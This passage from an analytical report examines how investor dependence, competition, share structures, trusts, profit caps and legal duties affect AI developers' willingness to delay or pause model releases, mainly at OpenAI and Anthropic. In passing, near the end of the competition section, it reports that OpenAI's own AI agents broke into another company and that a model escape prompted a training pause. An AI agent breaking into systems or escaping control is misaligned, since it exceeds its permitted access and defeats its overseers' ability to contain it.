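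The lost sales are harder to estimate. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5% a month, shelving it cost about $0.4 billion over those two months. But OpenAI may have lacked the chips to serve more customers, in which case shelving the model cost less. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power.

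OpenAI was also less short of cash than its losses suggest, and a funder has less influence once it has promised its money. In February, Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank promised most of OpenAI's latest large funding round, and no reported contract term let them withdraw over a delayed model. NVIDIA and SoftBank made their last payments within about a week of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is strong evidence against the idea that a developer with outside investors must release whatever it can, but only moderate evidence about how a developer in serious financial trouble would behave. A better test of that would be a company with three months of cash left and a model that had just failed its safety checks.

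### Outside investors and parent companies

Wang and colleagues gave their six highest scores on the 2023 White House commitments, all at least 60%, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors, while the other four have large profits. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last, though it had joined the commitments only five months before the scoring ended and sold few AI products of its own.

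The scores for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of a model, were just as mixed. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those 11 included Meta, Apple and NVIDIA, as well as much poorer companies such as Stability AI and Cohere. Some may have scored zero because they didn't want to describe their security in public.

The AI Safety Index, by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. Its July 2025 grades appear below beside the White House scores.

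| Developer | Lived on, in 2025 | White House score | Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside money | At least 60% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Outside money | 83% | C |
| Google DeepMind | A parent's profits | At least 60% (Google) | C− |
| xAI | Outside money | Didn't sign | D |
| Meta | The company's own profits | At least 60% | D |

The two best grades went to companies that depend on outside money, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this could easily be chance. In the index's detailed scores, xAI came just ahead of Meta, so the two profitable companies ranked third and fifth out of five. If funding made no difference, the profitable companies would rank this low or lower one time in five, since that happens in two of the ten ways to place two companies among five ranks.

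Comparing more companies wouldn't by itself isolate the effect of funding, because companies with different funding also differ in other ways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they needed outside investors because they had no parent company. Their beliefs could explain both Anthropic's high rating and its type of funding. Among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, the highest and lowest scorers, Anthropic and Cohere, both relied on outside investors, so the type of funding doesn't determine the score by itself. Rost (2026) had a similar difficulty in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, including voluntary commitments by developers. He concluded that six cases can suggest patterns but can't show what caused them.

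These ratings also measure what companies publish. A developer could score well for a detailed framework and then rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

### Competition, governments and beliefs

Competition explains the weakened promises better than funding does. Within about a year of each other, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their safety rules depend on what rivals do, and all three cited what other developers might do as the reason. Companies may prefer to blame rivals rather than investors, so these stated reasons deserve some suspicion. But Google was not under pressure from lenders, so it had no such financial motive to hide.

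Competition is less able to explain OpenAI's conduct in 2026. OpenAI paused its training even though Anthropic and Google were free to continue. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff that he was considering a joint pause with rival developers, which suggests that he saw a significant disadvantage in pausing alone. At least for pauses of a few weeks, OpenAI's conduct also contradicts some critics' claim that developers will drop any safety rule once it becomes inconvenient. These critics reason that investors and chip suppliers let only profit-maximising developers stay at the frontier.

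Governments have pushed safety commitments in both directions. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Dario Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience accede". The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed a contract with the department within hours. In September the department was still banning Anthropic's Mythos model.

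The dispute peaked in the same week that Anthropic rewrote its policy on pausing, so the company weakened one safety commitment and defended another within days, while its finances stayed the same. The department's contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, although the label threatened more revenue than that because it could drive away defence contractors. Emerson's theory predicts that a company will resist a customer it can do without. It does less to explain the change to the pausing policy, because no customer or investor is known to have opposed the original commitment.

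Laws can also hold commitments in place. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to show how its practices matched Californian and European rules, and said that some of its internal practices went further (OpenAI, 2026). Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code shows that a company can still avoid some of this pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it, so dependence on outside investors again didn't separate the companies that signed from the one that refused.

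OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 and paused its training in 2026. Altman was in charge both times, and in both years the company relied on outside money and faced strong competitors. Because these conditions stayed the same, none of them can explain the change by itself, though Altman's views may have changed.

OpenAI had much more cash committed in 2026, which fits the theory that financial security makes safety easier to afford, but its own agents had also broken into another company. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and OpenAI began to advocate international agreement on when development should slow or stop. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident and the second followed another escape, while no known pause followed a funding round. The timing suggests that the immediate cause was fear of what the models might do, though the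 cash probably made it easier to act on that fear.

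## Which safeguards hold when funders press or fail?

When OpenAI paused its training in 2026, investors had promised it plenty of money. A pause would be much harder for a developer with less cash or with an impatient investor it couldn't replace. Possible safeguards include limits on investors' votes and profits, different ways of paying staff, money set aside for delays, and promises that outsiders can enforce.

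### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has done much to separate voting power from financial stakes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General business, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
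| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General business, with 50.1% of the votes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |

Under these rules, outside investors can't vote out Anthropic's directors over a delayed release as long as the founders vote together. Anyone who bought a bankrupt shareholder's stake from its creditors couldn't either.

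This only works if the founders agree with each other. If most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Suppose the founders were divided over a board candidate who wanted faster releases, and she won 60% of the Class A votes. She would also get 60% of the special share's votes, so the other shareholders would decide the election. The special share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

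### What the trust can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees with no financial interest in it, so that they could weigh the public's interests against shareholders'. Ortutay's (2026) *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director also requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

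If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three wanted to release it, the seventh would decide. The trust couldn't replace that director without the committee's agreement. The trust can therefore count on a majority only if, before the dispute began, it and the founders chose a seventh director willing to side with it.

Most releases would never reach such a vote. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the risk, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This is probably the trust's most useful power over safety, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic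 all pointed to their rivals when they loosened their rules.

The trustees also need to know and understand what is happening. In 2023 the trust had a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Such a right would have been useful to OpenAI's directors before the release of ChatGPT. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could probably recognise a conflict of interest, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

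### Who can overrule or sue the trustees

Anthropic's founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the two groups could do so in a dispute over whether to delay a model for a few more months of testing. The trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against its own founders and staff.

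Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think an investor override makes such a trust workable. Their argument, summarised in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), starts with Unilever's purchase of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever accepted independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission and whom it couldn't easily remove. In 2021 those directors refused to renew a licence to sell the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried expects trustees who know that investors can remove them to push for their aims without going as far as the Ben & Jerry's directors did.

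When Fried made this argument, before the public offering, a large enough majority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. If NPR is right about the new terms, investors now need every founder's agreement to do so. That would make the trust safer from Amazon and Google, but weaken the check that Fried thought would keep the trustees moderate.

Somebody must also be able to act if the trustees neglect their duties. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. The founders' special share doesn't count towards the total. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth roughly $700 billion, excluding the non-voting stock held by its partners and its public benefit fund, so 10% would cost about $70 billion. Investors who first bought shares in the November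 2026 offering could not qualify before November 2027.

The high threshold excludes an investor who buys shares only to challenge the trustees for being too cautious. Amazon and Google apparently don't qualify either, because their shares have no votes. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders have little reason to sue trustees who allow unsafe but profitable plans. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but nobody outside Anthropic can do so purely on behalf of the public.

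### Profit caps and legal form

Weiss sets two tests for arrangements like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They must change decisions that would otherwise neglect safety, and they mustn't drive away so much money and talent that the public loses more than it gains. He doubts they pass either, mainly because investors' informal control can defeat directors' formal rights.

Profit caps have a similar weakness. OpenAI's 2019 cap limited what investors could earn on their shares, but a cloud company can also earn money by selling the developer computing power. Suppose it invests $10 billion, can earn at most another $10 billion on the shares, and sells the developer $100 billion of computing power at a profit of $30 billion. If a long pause halved those purchases, the cloud company would lose $15 billion of profit that the cap does not cover. Weiss adds that such investors often care more about early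 access to new technology than about returns on their shares.

He also argues that a cap can make investors less patient. If they can't share in much of the later growth, they have less reason to give up money now for stricter safety standards that pay off later. But they also have less to gain from a dangerous release that might make the company enormously valuable, so a cap could make them either more or less cautious.

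Weiss points out that directors can put safety first without the company being a public benefit corporation. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies can do so if they can plausibly say it will help the company in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay an example where the legal form might matter. In 2022 Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. That freedom could be valuable to a developer short of cash, which is an obvious takeover target, but it only helps directors who want to refuse.

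Anthropic's defenders can also cite its public offering against the claim that unusual structures put investors off. The company raised a record sum while telling buyers of Class A shares that they would generally be unable to affect any vote. According to Lichtenberg, finance professor Jay Ritter found that American technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after going public, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not be the reason, since strong companies can more easily insist on such terms. Weiss may still be right about a small developer that needs money within a month.

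### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Limits on shareholders' votes do little to restrain the staff and suppliers that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls superstakeholders. Employees on a salary and suppliers waiting for payment tend to prefer a stable company. Once they own shares, they also stand to gain from bigger risks. Startups pay them in shares because cash is short, so the shortage creates the problem.

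Anthropic's 5,300 employees held stock worth an estimated $232 billion after the offering, according to NPR. That is about $44 million each on average, or about $17 million if the estimate includes the founders' stakes. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose roughly $900,000 to $2.2 million on paper.

Staff who own shares can still care about safety. Many Anthropic employees joined because they worry about AI, and people this rich can afford to resign in protest. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but they could still persuade themselves that a higher share price is good for the world because it gives their charities more to spend.

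The *Amoral Drift* chapter proposes linking pay to safety, for example by giving employees more shares after three years if the company has met safety goals and avoided accidents. It suggests having an outside body like Anthropic's trust measure safety, since a board that had drifted from its mission could set easy goals. Three years is too short for dangers that may take a decade to appear, but few people would accept a job that made them wait ten years for these shares.

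Another idea is to pay staff and suppliers in cash, using loans that penalise the company for giving up its mission. One type of loan turns into shares if the company does so. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $100 billion, and it has borrowed $5 billion that would turn into a tenth of its shares if it dropped a safety commitment. Dropping the commitment would cancel the debt, raising the total value of the shares to $105 billion. The old shareholders would own only 90% of that, or $94.5 billion, so they would lose $5.5 billion.

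The loan stops working as a safeguard if the developer gets into serious trouble. If the whole business were worth only $7 billion, the shareholders would have $2 billion if the developer kept its promise and the loan stood, but $6.3 billion if it broke the promise and the loan turned into shares. Breaking the promise would therefore gain them $4.3 billion. A second type of loan, which the developer doesn't have to repay if it keeps its promises, works better in this case. The same shareholders would have $7 billion if the developer kept its promises and $2 billion if it didn't. Lenders would be hard to find, as the chapter acknowledges, because few investors would lend $5 billion hoping never to get it back.

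### What a 90-day delay costs

Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards, wants boards to fund possible launch delays in advance. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, what the company owes its customers, and the effect on cash, forecasts and staff pay. He chose 90 days as a stress test and doesn't recommend it for every delay.

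Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate. According to Mowshowitz, it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That is a profit of about $1.8 billion after about $15 billion of costs. The table assumes that a delay reduces one quarter's revenue but not costs.

| Revenue lost to the delay | Amount | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|
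| None | $0 | $1.8bn profit |
| 5% | $0.8bn | $1.0bn profit |
| 11% | $1.8bn | About zero |
| 25% | $4.2bn | $2.4bn loss |
| 50% | $8.4bn | $6.6bn loss |

A delay that cost Anthropic 25% of its revenue for the quarter would turn its profit into a loss and probably upset investors. But the loss would be about 1% of the cash Anthropic had after going public. A developer with the same revenue and expenses but only $5 billion in cash would run out after two such quarters. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Losing 25% of its $10 billion revenue would have raised its loss for the same quarter from $10.9 billion to $13.4 billion. The $11 billion it raised in November would cover less than three months of losses at that rate.

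Anthropic's position could also worsen if its growth stopped, because its purchase and lease payments in the year after September 2026 average $17.7 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. A board would therefore need to repeat the test before each major launch.

Modelling a delay doesn't provide the money to cover it, and a chief executive could use the figures to argue that the company can't afford to wait. Sharma therefore also wants boards to specify who can impose or override a pause and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. He wants clear consequences for managers who ignore the rules.

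### Reserves, budgets and spare suppliers

Cash reserves help most when a funder fails or refuses to invest again, because the developer can wait without asking anyone for money. They help less against lenders. If a developer has $5 billion but a loan requires it to keep $4 billion, it can spend only $1 billion on a pause before the lender can demand early repayment. The board should count as reserves only the money the developer can spend without breaking a loan condition.

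Managers can also spend a reserve on something else. OpenAI had no contract requiring it to keep its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research, and the research team reportedly never got its share. A developer could better protect a safety budget by paying outside testers in advance, or by giving the money to a separate trust that can spend it only on safety. If the developer later went bankrupt, its creditors couldn't simply treat the trust's money as the company's.

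The trust would have to receive the money while the developer was financially healthy. Otherwise the developer's bankruptcy estate could try to claw it back, as FTX's estate did with grants. The trust should also hold cash or bonds. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic put 846.8 million of its own shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a public benefit fund. That fund doesn't appear to be a budget for testing Anthropic's models, but a safety fund that held the developer's own shares would lose value just when the developer was in trouble.

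A protected budget can keep safety researchers employed, but managers can still move them to other projects or ignore their results. An editorial firewall at *The Washington Post* had the opposite weakness, since it protected individual stories but not reporters' jobs.

Using several suppliers protects a developer if one fails or tries to use its chips as leverage. Suppose a developer loses a supplier that provided 44% of its computing power, and its safety tests had used 5% of the original total. Keeping all the tests would take about 9% of what was left. The developer could manage that, but its sales team will also want those chips, so it needs a written rule that tests come first. Having more suppliers wouldn't help much in a general chip shortage.

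### Conditions that the state can enforce

Attorneys general have long enforced promises to charities. Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the leverage to set conditions on its 2025 restructuring, including a safety committee that can stop a release. They have no similar leverage over Anthropic, which has never had a charity as its parent.

OpenAI had a year to find at least two directors for its nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI appointed one of them, Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano founded ARC, the research group that returned FTX's money, so he has technical knowledge that most outside directors lack. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final agreement was stronger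 than earlier proposals. She still worries about the many directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The conditions could also change. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement. A funder could press for this by making its next investment depend on the change, as investors did with the restructuring. The attorneys general would then have to choose between weakening the safeguard and risking a funding crisis at a company that employs thousands of people.

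Laws that make a published safety framework binding apply to developers regardless of who owns them. But in the Anthropic example, a delay that reduced one quarter's revenue by even 5% would cost the company about 800 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The EU could impose such a fine only if breaking the framework also broke the Act.

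A developer under pressure from investors can still rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days, which makes such rewrites more visible but doesn't stop a developer from giving a weak reason.

Legal duties have an advantage over contracts if a developer goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company can ask a court to let it drop a contract, as FTX did with a sponsorship deal, and a developer could do the same with a contract that pays for safety tests. Bankruptcy also halts most lawsuits against the company, but American law lets the government keep enforcing safety rules, though not collect fines. A regulator could therefore still insist on the safeguards the law requires.

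### Records of who can stop a release

Investors could ask for proof that a developer's safeguards work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose questions that anyone who builds or funds advanced AI should answer publicly. They ask who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A useful answer would include:

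- the name of the person who makes the decision;
- the date when the arrangement took effect;
- a figure that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after somebody objected;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has.

The developer would write a record before each important decision, showing who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The public would see a summary, and an independent supervisor would see everything, including the names of those who objected. A junior researcher could then oppose a release without future employers finding out. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to start by publishing this information voluntarily. Contracts that let an outsider stop a release would come next, followed by laws.

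Such records would help with the quiet influence that resource dependence theory predicts, because they would show who decided to drop a test and whether anyone objected, though not necessarily the real reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues also accept that a record is of little use unless somebody can act on it.

A funder could supply those consequences by making its next payment depend on the developer having a tested way to stop a release. The condition would burden the developer little in a normal year, and a funder worried about a disaster would have good reason to want it. But a funder in a hurry for revenue is unlikely to ask for it, and one that goes bankrupt can no longer withhold a payment.
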